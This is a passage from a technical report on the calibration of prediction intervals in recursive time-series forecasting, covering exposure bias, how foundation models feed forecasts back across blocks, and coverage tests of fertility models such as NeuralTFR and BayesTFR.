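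Daily stock returns are much less persistent than interest rates, so the assumption that greatly reduced coverage for interest rates barely reduced it for stock returns. For S&P 500 returns, the first method had 86% coverage at 20 days and 85% at 130.

### A network running on its own predictions

In ordinary one-step training, a network's inputs are always observed values, but in a recursive forecast they soon include its own predictions. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias. They usually explain it as distribution shift, meaning that the predictions differ statistically from real observations, so the network receives inputs that were rare or absent in training.

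*Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (June 2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. If the inputs omit part of the relevant history, the training data may not determine the right output for an input that contains predictions.

In the paper's example, each value in a series repeats the value from three steps earlier, but the network receives only the latest two values. When both are 1, the next value may be 1 or −1, depending on the value before them. If 1 and −1 are equally likely, the best single prediction is 0. The forecaster feeds this prediction back into the network, so the next inputs are 1 followed by 0.

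The training data also contain a moment when the latest two observed values were 0 and 1, and the next value was −1. In the forecast, however, the correct next value is 1, because that was the value three steps earlier. The correct output for the same two numbers therefore depends on whether the 0 was observed or predicted. A network that receives only the numbers cannot get both cases right, even with unlimited training data, but it could if each input were tagged as observed or predicted.

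The paper also proves a more general result. Suppose the best one-step rule leads a recursive forecast to inputs that never occur in the data. Changing the rule only for those inputs doesn't affect its one-step accuracy, but it does change the forecast two steps ahead. One-step training therefore can't determine which of the two rules a network learns.

This result applies less strictly to a noisy series. With normal innovations, any combination of inputs can occur, so unlimited data would determine the best one-step rule everywhere. But a real record may contain few or no examples near the inputs that a recursive forecast reaches. A simple equation then extrapolates in a known way, while a flexible network's predictions could be almost anything.

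For a given number of steps ahead, the paper compares the network's squared error on its own predictions with the lowest error that any method could achieve from the same inputs and their tags. It splits the difference into three parts:

- Mismatch from training: how much lower the error would be for the best network of the same kind, trained on these inputs.
- Limits of the network: how much further an ideal rule could reduce the error using the same numbers.
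- Missing tags: how much an ideal rule would gain from knowing which inputs were predictions.

Retraining can remove only the first part. The usual account of exposure bias as distribution shift mostly concerns that part, while the example above concerns the third.

The experiments used three series: a simulated chaotic process, hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and weather measurements. Small networks received 20 past values and forecast 20 steps recursively. The further ahead the networks forecast, the better a simple classifier could distinguish their inputs from real stretches of data. The difference was clearest for the transformer data and weak for the weather data.

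The researchers then saved the inputs that the original networks had produced and trained new networks on them. The new networks often matched or beat the originals for the chaotic series and the weather, but did substantially worse for the transformer, even though its inputs differed most from the training data. Adding tags made little difference. Fitting another network to the same inputs therefore does not always fix exposure bias.

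Another approach is to train the network on its own predictions from the start. In scheduled sampling, the trainer gradually replaces observed inputs with predictions, so the network's forecasts change along with its training inputs. The table gives the mean squared error of the complete recursive forecasts divided by the error after ordinary one-step training, so values below 1 are improvements.

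| Series | First third of steps, no tags | First third, with tags | Last third, no tags | Last third, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic process | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 1.04 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Weather | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The improvement at long horizons is clear only for the chaotic process. Results with tags varied widely for the other two series, with a reported variation in the last third of 0.13 for the transformer series and 0.31 for the weather series. The networks trained with tags often produced inputs that were easier for the other networks too. Training on predictions may therefore help partly by keeping the forecast where the next step is easier to predict.

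In *AROpt*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) obtained larger gains with networks that output a block of steps at a time. During training, they ran the network through several blocks and added up the errors, halving the weight of each successive block. If a block had a smaller error than the one before it, they reduced its influence on training by 20%, because they expected errors to grow when a network runs on its own predictions. Networks trained to output short blocks could then forecast more than 7.5 times as far ahead, often more accurately than networks built for the longer horizon.

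Training a model to predict several steps together can also help. In *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026) studied a network that continues simulated earthquake recordings over hundreds of recursive steps. When it failed, the forecast wave typically kept roughly the right frequency and size but slipped out of step with the true wave. Training the network to predict four segments at once, rather than one, accounted for almost all of the improvement in the tests.

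An interval can't easily capture such a drift in timing if every sample path uses the same faulty rule. If a network's waves are 0.1% too fast, they are a tenth of a cycle ahead after 100 cycles. For a sine wave, the resulting error can reach 62% of the amplitude, and all the paths share it.

All three studies measured the accuracy of point forecasts but not the coverage of intervals. Smaller errors raise coverage if the intervals stay the same width. But a forecaster who retrains a network usually recalculates the intervals too, so better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration.

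### A wrong model or a changed world

Intervals usually ignore uncertainty about the choice of model, as in the oil-price example. Chatfield adds that analysts often try many models on the same data and choose the one that fits best, which makes the fit look better than it is. Sample paths from the chosen model then use residuals that are too small.

A change in the world has a similar effect, and it can be hard to notice at short horizons. Suppose an AR(1) has a slope of 0.9 and innovations with a standard deviation of 1. Its long-run mean falls by 3, but the fitted model still has the old mean. The forecast is then too high by

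3 × (1 − 0.9^h)

On average, the forecast is too high by 0.3 at step 1 and by 2.4 at step 15. The latest observation keeps the first forecast close to the truth, but later forecasts return toward the old mean. Coverage of 80% intervals falls from 78% at step 1 to 71% at step 5 and 58% at step 15. At step 15, 41% of outcomes lie below the interval and only 1% lie above it.

Simulating more sample paths or refitting the model to data from before the change doesn't reveal the error, because the forecasts still return to the old mean.

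Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2021), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, used hourly electricity prices for Germany and Austria from 2013 to forecast average prices over the first 1 to 17 weeks of 2014. Prices had dropped in December 2013, just before the forecast period. A neural network that simulated future paths gave biased forecasts, especially over the longer periods, even though the researchers had given recent observations more weight. A linear model with weather data did worst. The researchers attribute its narrow intervals partly to ignoring uncertainty about the parameters, and suspect that it gave old prices too much weight.

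Their own method stayed close to the actual prices only when it used separate wind and temperature readings from about 150 series. With weather data averaged across stations, it was biased at the end of the period too. Some of the apparently unpredictable change was therefore predictable from more detailed weather data. But the comparison covers a single four-month period, so it can't show how common these failures are.

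*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) tested Swiss inflation forecasts from Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together. At 6 months, and especially at 12, too many outcomes fell near the extremes of the forecast distributions, a U-shaped pattern typical of overconfident forecasts. The evidence against the 12-month forecasts was strongest during the COVID-19 period.

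The decline was not steady, however. The study found miscalibration one month ahead but no evidence of it three months ahead. A test that tracked the evidence over time detected the one-month miscalibration, which a conventional test on the whole sample missed.

### Coverage by horizon in published tests

Rob Hyndman wrote in a post republished by R-bloggers that almost all prediction intervals from time-series models are too narrow. His evidence included a 2002 paper he co-wrote, in which nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing contained 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. If the errors were normal and the forecasts unbiased, those intervals were only 54% to 77% as wide as they should have been. He attributed the shortfall to sources of uncertainty that the intervals leave out.

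In the study by Chudý and colleagues, coverage changed with the horizon. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals for the average over the next 20 or 130 days.

| Method | Stock returns, 20 days | Stock returns, 130 days | Interest rates, 20 days | Interest rates, 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled history | 89.9% | 81.6% | 89.3% | 75.9% |
| Simulated paths | 82.5% | 62.6% | 42.5% | 45.7% |
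| Robust Bayesian | 92.0% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 72.4% |

The first method joins random stretches of past data into artificial histories and measures how much their averages vary. The second simulates sample paths from a fitted time-series model. The third is a more cautious version of the Bayesian method described above, designed to keep its coverage for any degree of persistence within a broad range.

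The fall in coverage from 89.9% to 81.6% is unlikely to be due to chance. The 130-day test for stock returns had 178 non-overlapping periods. If those periods were independent, the standard error of the 81.6% estimate is about 3 percentage points.

For interest rates, the intervals from simulated paths had poor coverage at both horizons, probably because many of them were in the wrong place. They contained far fewer outcomes than the intervals from resampled history even though their median width was greater, so narrowness was not the main reason.

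Coverage also fell for methods that don't feed forecasts back in as inputs, such as the one based on resampled history. An earlier version of that method used the averages of all stretches of the original record that were as long as the forecast period. In simulations with 260 observations, short memory and no heavy tails, the earlier version's 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes at 20 steps and 48% at 130.

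Much of this fall occurs because averages within the record vary less around its mean than future averages do. Suppose the observations are independent with variance s², and the forecast for the average of the next m values is the mean of all T observations. The average of m values within the record differs from that mean with variance s²(1/m − 1/T), because the mean includes those values. It does not include the future values, so the forecast error has variance s²(1/m + 1/T). With T = 260, the standard deviation within the record is 93% of that of the forecast error for m = 20, but only 58% for m = 130. The longer stretches also overlap heavily, so the record contains little information about the distribution of their averages.

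A longer record slowed the decline in coverage but did not eliminate it. Karmakar and colleagues simulated series of 8,736 hourly observations with heavy-tailed noise and long memory. The best method's 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes one week ahead and 81.6% four weeks ahead.

Among neural models, the horizon affects calibration most when the forecast extends beyond the block a model outputs in one pass. Adler and colleagues found that all the foundation models they ran recursively were overconfident in long-term forecasts. These models became more overconfident when made to output shorter blocks, which required more passes. Two other models, which produced the whole long-term forecast without feeding any output back in, tended to be better calibrated and were not significantly overconfident or underconfident.

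In shorter forecasts, calibration worsened as the horizon grew, but often only slightly. On several data sets, the foundation models' calibration errors were still around 5 percentage points or less at 64 steps. Coverage therefore often falls sharply at long horizons, but not always.

### Intervals that are too wide

Overestimating persistence, unlike underestimating it, makes coverage too high at long horizons. Suppose the true process is an AR(1) with a slope of 0.9, but the forecaster treats it as a random walk and estimates the innovations' spread from the changes between successive values. Averaged over starting points, the 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes at step 1, 84% at step 5, 92% at step 15 and 98% at step 30. The random-walk forecast stays at the latest value, which is often too high or too low, and this error keeps coverage at long horizons from being even higher.

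Intervals from exponential smoothing never stop widening, and in the electricity study they became too wide as the period grew. Hyndman and colleagues found that intervals from the same family of methods were too narrow on other data, so whether a method is overconfident depends on the series as well as the method.

Intervals can also be wide by design. The robust Bayesian intervals for stock returns contained 96% of outcomes at 130 days because the method allows for persistence that the returns did not have. They were nearly twice as wide as the intervals from resampled history. The same precaution was not enough for interest rates, where coverage at 130 days was only 72%.

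Another cause is an output distribution with the wrong shape. Adler and colleagues attached different output distributions to the same foundation models. Normal distributions were consistently underconfident, while more flexible distributions and directly predicted quantiles were better calibrated. The researchers suggest the normal distribution is too inflexible for the data.

Heavy tails can produce this result. Suppose the real errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. These large values raise the standard deviation, so a normal distribution with the same standard deviation is too wide for ordinary errors. Its 80% intervals contain 89% of outcomes, but its 99% intervals contain only 98%, so they miss twice as many outcomes as they should.

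The same method's intervals can be too wide at one nominal level and too narrow at another. FLAIR, a forecasting method in *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), treats a series as a changing level multiplied by a repeating seasonal pattern. On hospital data, its 50% intervals contained 56% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 93%. Coverage varied much more between data sets. FLAIR's 80% intervals contained 65% of outcomes for road traffic, 96% for exchange rates and 97% for a collection of US economic series. *Don't Learn the Shape* attributes the low coverage for traffic to variation within the day that the multiplied pattern does not capture.

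Adler and colleagues also found that ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each data set, were usually underconfident. On monthly patent data, however, every model was overconfident. ARIMA was worse calibrated than the foundation models on an artificial AR(1) series with a slope of 0.9, although an ARIMA model can represent that process exactly. Fitting the series as a random walk could cause this, but the study does not identify the reason.

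### Opposite errors in one average

Average coverage can match the nominal level even when some intervals are too narrow and others too wide. Suppose half the series in a test have a true slope of 0.95 but a fitted slope of 0.90, and the other half have a true slope of 0.9 but are forecast as random walks. At step 15, averaged over starting points, the 80% intervals contain about 67% of outcomes for the first half and 92% for the second. Overall coverage is almost exactly 80%, although neither half is calibrated.

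Coverage can also vary widely within one of these groups. For the random-walk forecasts, it is 98% at step 15 when the series starts at its mean and 74% when it starts two standard deviations away. Nearly all the misses lie below the interval after a high start and above it after a low start, because the forecasts are too extreme in both directions, and these errors cancel in the average.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found this pattern of overly extreme forecasts in other cases across models and data sets. Overestimating persistence would produce this pattern, but so would other faults, such as treating a temporary peak as the start of a trend.

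Two mistakes can cancel within a single interval. The US Congressional Budget Office publishes long-term ranges for economic growth, and some of them resemble the intervals Müller and Watson obtained with their Bayesian method. According to Chudý and colleagues, Müller and Watson attributed part of the similarity to two omissions by the office. It ignored uncertainty about the parameters, which made its ranges too narrow, and a possible tendency for strong growth to be followed by weaker growth, which made them too wide. The resulting width may be about right, but only while the two mistakes are about the same size.

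Errors can also cancel over time, when intervals are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore calculates coverage for every run of 100 consecutive outcomes at a given horizon and measures how far these figures typically are from the nominal level. Coverage varies between runs even when the intervals are correct. For correct 80% intervals, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 independent outcomes, and larger with overlapping forecasts at long horizons. Coverage of 65% or 95% in one run is therefore weaker evidence of a fault at long horizons than at one step ahead.

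## What is lost when a model feeds back one value instead of a sample?

Sample paths carry uncertainty forward because each path continues from a different value. Some models save computation by feeding back a single value instead, usually the median of the forecast. The network receives this median in the same form as an observation, so its next interval includes only the uncertainty of a forecast that starts from a known value.

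For a random walk whose innovations have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the next value extends 1.96 on either side of the latest observation, which is also the median. If the model feeds the median back, it gives the same interval at every later step. By step 9 the forecast error has a standard deviation of 3, so the interval contains only 49% of outcomes, even if the one-step model is perfect.

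Point feedback loses less when the effects of innovations fade. In the worked example from the first section, the 80% interval three steps ahead should extend 9.6 on either side of the forecast. With point feedback it extends 7.7 and contains 70% of outcomes. If the values of a series are independent, point feedback loses nothing, because the next value doesn't depend on the one fed back.

Feeding back medians can also narrow the intervals by making the network underestimate volatility. A run of medians contains no innovations, so it is smoother than a real series. Suppose a network estimates volatility from the size of recent changes, and half of the changes in its input come from a flat run of medians. Its variance estimate then falls by half, and its next interval is about 30% narrower than the usual one-step interval.

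In models that output blocks of steps, the interval width follows a sawtooth pattern. Within a block, the intervals can widen correctly, because the network learned in training how far outcomes stray at each distance from the last observation. For the random walk and a block of 64 steps, the 80% interval widens from ±1.3 at step 1 to ±10.3 at step 64. The model then feeds back its medians as if they were observations, so at step 65 the interval drops to ±1.3 and contains only 13% of outcomes.

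### Three ways to feed a forecast back

Adler and colleagues (October 2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) describe three procedures that foundation models use for forecasts longer than one block. The table gives how many times the network must run to forecast 256 steps in blocks of 64.

| Procedure | Models | What the network receives for the next block | Network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point feedback | Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM | One history, extended with the mean or median at each step | 4 |
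| Branching | Moirai 2.0 | Nine histories, each extended with a different quantile | 28 |
| Trajectories | Toto 1.0 | Many histories (here 100), each extended with random draws | 301 |

All three start with one run on the observed data. Each of the three later blocks then needs one run per history.

A trajectory is a sample path built one block at a time. *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toto 1.0, a model from the software-monitoring company Datadog. The model outputs a mixture of Student's t distributions for each of the next 64 steps. The forecaster extends a trajectory by drawing one value from the distribution at each step.

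Branching is a compromise between the other two. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, point out that a network expecting one value per step can't take nine quantiles as input, and that reducing them to a median or mean discards information about uncertainty. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Forecast the 10%, 20%, …, 90% quantiles for every step of the first block.
2. Make nine copies of the history. Extend the first with the 10% quantiles, the second with the 20% quantiles, and so on.
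3. Run the network on each copy. This gives 9 × 9 = 81 values for every step of the next block.
4. At each step, take the nine quantiles of these 81 values. They are the forecast for that step, and they extend the nine copies for the following block.

Without the last step, the number of copies would grow to 81, then 729, and so on.

When Liu and colleagues added branching to an early version of the model, its CRPS fell 3.6%, from 0.553 to 0.533, while the error of its central forecast fell only 1.1%. This is consistent with branching mainly improving the description of uncertainty, although the CRPS doesn't measure calibration separately.

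### What branching leaves out

Branching still loses part of the uncertainty, because no copy continues from a value below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile. A fifth of outcomes fall outside that range, and for a normal distribution they account for about 65% of the variance. The procedure weights the nine quantiles equally, which gives them a standard deviation 0.77 times that of the full normal distribution.

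The table shows the effect on 80% intervals for the random walk, with blocks of 64 steps and a model that matches the process exactly. Coverage is in brackets.

| Step | Correct interval | Point feedback | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | ±10.3 | ±10.3 (80%) | ±10.3 (80%) |
| 65 | ±10.3 | ±1.3 (13%) | ±9.0 (73%) |
| 128 | ±14.5 | ±10.3 (64%) | ±10.9 (67%) |
| 129 | ±14.6 | ±1.3 (9%) | ±9.6 (60%) |
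| 192 | ±17.8 | ±10.3 (54%) | ±12.4 (63%) |
| 193 | ±17.8 | ±1.3 (7%) | ±11.1 (58%) |
| 256 | ±20.5 | ±10.3 (48%) | ±12.4 (56%) |

Branching prevents most of the sudden drop at the start of a block, but at the end of a block its intervals are not much wider than those from point feedback. They also stop widening from one block to the next after the third, because reducing 81 values to nine then removes as much spread as a new block adds. Sampling enough trajectories would instead give correct intervals at every step in this example, since the draws come from the whole distribution.

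### Calibration without feedback

Adler and colleagues first tested forecasts of 64 steps, which all five of their foundation models can produce without feeding any predictions back in. They used these models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) without retraining, and fitted the two baselines, ARIMA and N-BEATS, to the data being forecast. The six data sets were hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings every five minutes, heart rates every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patent filings.

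The table gives the study's two calibration measures in percentage points, with the range across the five foundation models. The calibration error is the average over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% and can be at most 50 points. The signed error is the average over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals and is positive for overconfidence.

| Data | Calibration error: foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA | Signed error: foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
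|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 | −2.4 to +0.7 | −4.0 | −35.1 |
| Shop sales | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 | −2.6 to +5.1 | −20.3 | −25.9 |
| Glucose | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 | −5.0 to +3.4 | −17.2 | −28.0 |
| Heart rate | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 | −6.1 to +10.5 | −24.3 | −41.1 |
| Crime | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | −4.1 to +1.5 | −20.7 | −33.7 |
| Patents | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 | +2.8 to +20.1 | +32.2 | +3.1 |

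Except on the patent data, the foundation models were mostly well calibrated and the baselines were underconfident. The four nominal levels average 50%, so ARIMA's signed error of −41.1 for heart rates means that its intervals contained 91% of outcomes on average. These intervals were also more than twice as wide as the corresponding ranges of the data. Intervals taken from the long-run distribution, ignoring recent readings, would have been much narrower.

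The foundation models were well calibrated, but their intervals were not always sharp. For reviews, the intervals were about a fifth as wide as the corresponding ranges of the data. For glucose, they were between 76% and 100% as wide, so the models narrowed the range of likely values only a little.

Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models because they are trained to minimise a quantile loss, which rewards calibrated quantiles. Some of the evidence is limited, since the heart-rate data come from six series and the crime data from five. The measures also pool all horizons, and *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* found more miscalibration when it measured horizons separately.

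### Calibration in long recursive forecasts

For the long-range test, Adler and colleagues extended the forecasts to 256 steps and dropped the heart-rate and patent data, which were too short. They ran Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 recursively with different block lengths, using both branching and 100 trajectories. They reported no long-range results for point feedback, so the case against it rests on the mechanism rather than on this test.

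The overconfidence described in the previous section appeared under both procedures and grew as the blocks became shorter. With branching, the signed error was often above 15 points for blocks of 16 or 32 steps and fell steeply for longer blocks. An error above 15 points means that intervals with an average nominal level of 50% contained less than 35% of outcomes. At the same block length, trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching.

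The random-walk calculation gives the same pattern for branching. At step 256, the 80% intervals contain the true value 30% of the time with blocks of 16 steps, 56% with blocks of 64 and 67% with blocks of 128. Coverage is lower with shorter blocks because the procedure discards the outer parts of the distribution more often.

This can't explain why trajectories were also overconfident. One possible reason is how Adler and colleagues drew the values. The three models output only quantiles, so the researchers interpolated linearly between these to get a distribution to sample from. Interpolation doesn't define values beyond the outermost quantiles, so the width of the intervals also depends on how the sampling treated the tails.

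TiRex and YingLong, the two better-calibrated models from the previous section, fed nothing back. They also needed far less computation. YingLong forecasts a long stretch (2,048 steps in this study) in one pass. TiRex marks future steps as missing and forecasts them from the observed data. They also differ from the other models in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The effect of block length is stronger evidence because it appeared within the same model.

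In Liu and colleagues' tests, Moirai 2.0 also did better with fewer passes. Its CRPS fell from 0.560 to 0.527 when the network output several patches at once instead of one.

### Steps drawn independently within a block

Adler and colleagues give two reasons why recursion harms long forecasts. The first is that errors accumulate, and they do so faster with shorter blocks. The second applies specifically to sampling. A model that outputs a block usually gives a separate distribution for each step, without modeling how the steps are related. If the forecaster samples each distribution independently, the values may form a path that the real series would never follow, even though each value is plausible by itself.

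In the worked example, an innovation that raises the first value also raises the second, and the forecast for the third step depends on both. Suppose a model outputs the first two steps as a block, with the correct distribution for each, and the forecaster draws them independently. The draws are then uncorrelated, so more of their variation cancels out. The standard deviation at step 3 falls from 7.5 to 7.1, and coverage of the 80% interval falls to 78%.

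The distortion can be much greater in a long block. For the random walk, the average of the next 64 values has a standard deviation of 4.7, but only 0.7 if the forecaster draws each value independently from its correct distribution. A network that bases its next forecast on the average level of recent data would therefore receive almost the same level from every trajectory, and the trajectories would spread too little in the next block.

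A network that uses only the last value would not be affected, because that value still has the correct distribution. A network that uses recent changes might become underconfident, because its input is far more volatile than the real series. Near the end of the block, successive values in a trajectory typically differ by about 11, compared with 1 in the real series. Independent sampling therefore doesn't always produce overconfidence, though it may have contributed to it in these tests.

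This second problem disappears when each block is a single step, as in DeepAR, because every draw then depends on the previous one. Very short blocks therefore avoid the distortion but require more passes, which gives errors more chances to compound. Adler and colleagues found that longer blocks were better calibrated, so the number of passes seems to have mattered more, though their study did not measure the two effects separately.

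A forecaster could reduce the distortion by linking each block's quantiles into whole paths, as Nixtla's program does, instead of drawing each value separately. Feeding these paths back would keep some of the relation between steps, provided the correlations estimated from past data still hold.

### Which models still feed back one value?

Recent foundation models mostly avoid the problem by forecasting further in one pass. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a review, contrasts models that feed back each patch (a short run of steps) with TiRex, whose missing-value method prevents errors from passing between patches. For this method, developers hide random runs of patches during training, so the network learns to forecast several patches ahead from the data before the gap. Its intervals can then widen across the gap, because training compares them with real outcomes at each distance.

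*HART* (2026) uses the same training method. One drawback, which *Timestral* points out, is that the hidden patches are also unavailable as observations for forecasts that start later in the same training series.

*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the sampled trajectories of Toto 1.0 with a single pass. A forecast of 1,024 steps, which took the older model up to 16 sequential passes, now takes one. Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos-Bolt, also outputs many patches in one pass. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) trained it first on short outputs and then on longer ones, so that it could make long forecasts without such workarounds. It gives 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, where most models give nine.

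Point feedback is now used mainly as a fallback for very long forecasts. According to Adler and colleagues, Chronos-Bolt uses it beyond 64 steps and TimesFM beyond 128. Toto 2.0 offers it as an option. Toto's input marks each value as observed or missing. When the model forecasts in several rounds, the program inserts the medians from each round and marks them as observed, so nothing in the next round's input shows that they were forecasts.

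Khwaja and colleagues offer this option because a single pass can lose coherence over very long horizons. In their tests on artificial signals, single-pass forecasts generally remained stable up to about 768 steps. For forecasts of 2,048 to 8,192 steps they used the median method, and the larger models still followed the signals well. But these signals were sums of regular waves, which a good model can predict almost exactly, so there was little uncertainty to lose. The tests compared the central forecasts with the signals and did not measure coverage.

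Forecasting in one pass doesn't guarantee that intervals widen at the right rate either. According to Khwaja and colleagues, classical methods widen their intervals appropriately with the horizon when their model is right for the series, but foundation models still don't. Feeding back medians doesn't always ruin coverage. The fertility network of Ciganda and colleagues does this, and its intervals kept their coverage.

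## How did one recursive network's intervals fare over fifteen years of fertility?

NeuralTFR, a network by Ciganda and colleagues, forecasts the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she had children at the rate of women of that age in a given year. It feeds only its median forecast back in as input, which would normally make its later intervals too narrow. The intervals kept their coverage because the network learned a separate width for each year ahead.

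The network takes in twelve years of a population's fertility rates and forecasts the next year. It then feeds the median of that forecast back in as input and repeats the process to year 15. For every year it outputs five quantiles, which give a median, an 80% interval and a 95% interval. Ciganda and colleagues refit the network ten times and took the median of each quantile across the refits, so disagreement between them does not widen the intervals.

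### Learning a width for each year

Training minimises the quantile loss at every one of the fifteen steps. For a predicted quantile q at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, or (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

Suppose the network predicts a 90% quantile, q, of 1.9 births per woman for some year. An outcome of 2.1 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while an outcome of 1.7 gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A small increase in q reduces the loss for every outcome above q and increases it, a ninth as fast, for every outcome below. The two effects balance when nine times as many outcomes lie below q as above, which makes q the 90% quantile.

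For year 15, those outcomes are real fertility rates fifteen years after the last observation. The quantiles therefore have to be far enough apart to cover fifteen years of innovations and the error of the median that the network fed itself, even though the input contains no information about this uncertainty.

The network also needs an input that identifies the year being forecast, so Ciganda and colleagues give it the step number. The table shows why, using a random walk whose innovations have a standard deviation of 1. The fed-back median is then always the last observation, so no other input usefully distinguishes one step from the next. Each cell gives the best 80% interval the network could learn, with its coverage in brackets.

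| What the network learns from | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes one step ahead only | ±1.3 (80%) | ±1.3 (43%) | ±1.3 (26%) |
| Outcomes at all 15 steps, no step number | ±3.5 (over 99%) | ±3.5 (88%) | ±3.5 (63%) |
| Outcomes at all 15 steps, with step number | ±1.3 (80%) | ±2.9 (80%) | ±5.0 (80%) |

Without the step number, the network would learn one interval width for all fifteen steps. The intervals would still cover 80% of outcomes on average, but they would be much too wide at first and too narrow later. A recurrent network might learn to count steps in its memory, but supplying the number makes this unnecessary.

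The idea of training quantiles at every horizon goes back at least to *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017), which forecasts demand for products on Amazon. Their network does not take its own forecasts as inputs. It computes a separate summary of the history for each horizon, which they consider necessary because it gives the rest of the network the distance to that horizon. They advise against feeding quantiles back, because the quantile of a sum is not generally the sum of the quantiles. In the random walk, the 90% quantile of one innovation is 1.28, but the 90% quantile of the sum of two is 1.81, not 2.56.

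NeuralTFR generates its central forecast recursively but, like a direct forecast, bases its interval widths on outcomes at each horizon. DeepAR, by contrast, learns only the distribution of the next step and uses simulation for later steps.

With this design, the network can learn interval widths only for horizons that occur often enough in the record, and one training example, with twelve years of input and fifteen of outcomes, spans 27 years. In the first version of their paper, Ciganda and colleagues explained that a longer horizon would leave too few examples for stable training. For the 1995 origin, a complete example has to start its forecast in 1980 or earlier, before very low fertility became common.

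The network also produces no sample paths. The United Nations needs them for its population projections because births in one year determine how many potential mothers there are decades later.

### The models in the comparison

Ciganda and colleagues compared the network with four other models on 144 populations, using forecast origins of 1995, 2000 and 2006. The simplest was a random walk with drift. Two were regressions, one linear and one using a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can bend to fit the data. The fourth was BayesTFR, the model behind the United Nations' fertility projections.

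BayesTFR divides the history of fertility into phases. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe how it works, in steps of five years. During the long decline from high fertility, each new value is

f(t+1) = f(t) − d(f(t)) + ε

where d is the expected fall over five years. It depends on the current level through a fixed type of curve, under which fertility falls slowly at first, fastest about halfway down, and slowly again at the end. Each country has its own version of the curve, but the model treats these versions as draws from one worldwide distribution. A country with few observations therefore borrows information from the others.

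After the decline, fertility follows an AR(1) around 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself:

f(t+1) = 2.1 + ρ(f(t) − 2.1) + ε

In the 2014 paper, ρ is 0.89 and the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.10. Raftery and colleagues estimated both values from 21 countries, 19 of them in Europe. A country counted as having entered this phase only after two successive five-year increases from below 2 births per woman. The data used to model low fertility therefore excluded countries where fertility stayed low without recovering.

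This can reduce coverage. For a country at 1.7 births per woman, the equation gives a forecast of 1.82 after fifteen years and an 80% interval from 1.62 to 2.02. If fertility has no tendency to rise, and the innovations are as large as the model assumes, the interval would contain only 65% of outcomes, with about 32% below it and 3% above. *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) describes a later version of BayesTFR that makes the assumption less rigid by letting each country have its own long-term mean and ρ.

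The curve for the declining phase can also have the wrong form. Susmann and Alkema (2023) warn in *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model* that this may bias long-term projections or give their intervals the wrong coverage. In Zambia, for example, fertility had recently been falling faster, but the middle of BayesTFR's fitted curves did not follow this change. Replacing the fixed curve with a spline generally reduced projection errors.

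### BayesTFR's earlier record

BayesTFR had already done fairly well in tests by its developers. In *Probabilistic Projections of the TFR for All Countries* (2011), Alkema, Raftery and colleagues fitted it to data up to 1980 and compared its 80% intervals with fertility over the next thirty years.

| Period forecast | Outcomes below the interval | Outcomes above the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
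| 1980–1985 | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| 1985–1990 | 10% | 11% | 79% |
| 1990–1995 | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| 1995–2000 | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 2000–2005 | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 2005–2010 | 15% | 7% | 78% |

Coverage stayed close to 80% for fifteen years and then declined as more outcomes fell below the intervals. Most misses in the forecasts from 1995 were also below the intervals, with 19% of outcomes below and 4% above in the first five years. Alkema and colleagues judged the intervals reasonably well calibrated and noted that the model had slightly overpredicted fertility in the more recent periods.

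Liu and Raftery found a larger shortfall for 2005 to 2015, when the 80% intervals contained 74.0% of outcomes and the 95% intervals 86.7%. They suspected that uncertainty about the starting state was the cause. About 120 of the world's roughly 200 countries lack long-standing, high-quality birth registration, so their past fertility rates come largely from surveys and censuses. In Nigeria, even the most reliable type of survey estimate had a typical error of 0.4 births per woman, and the least reliable had errors above 1.3.

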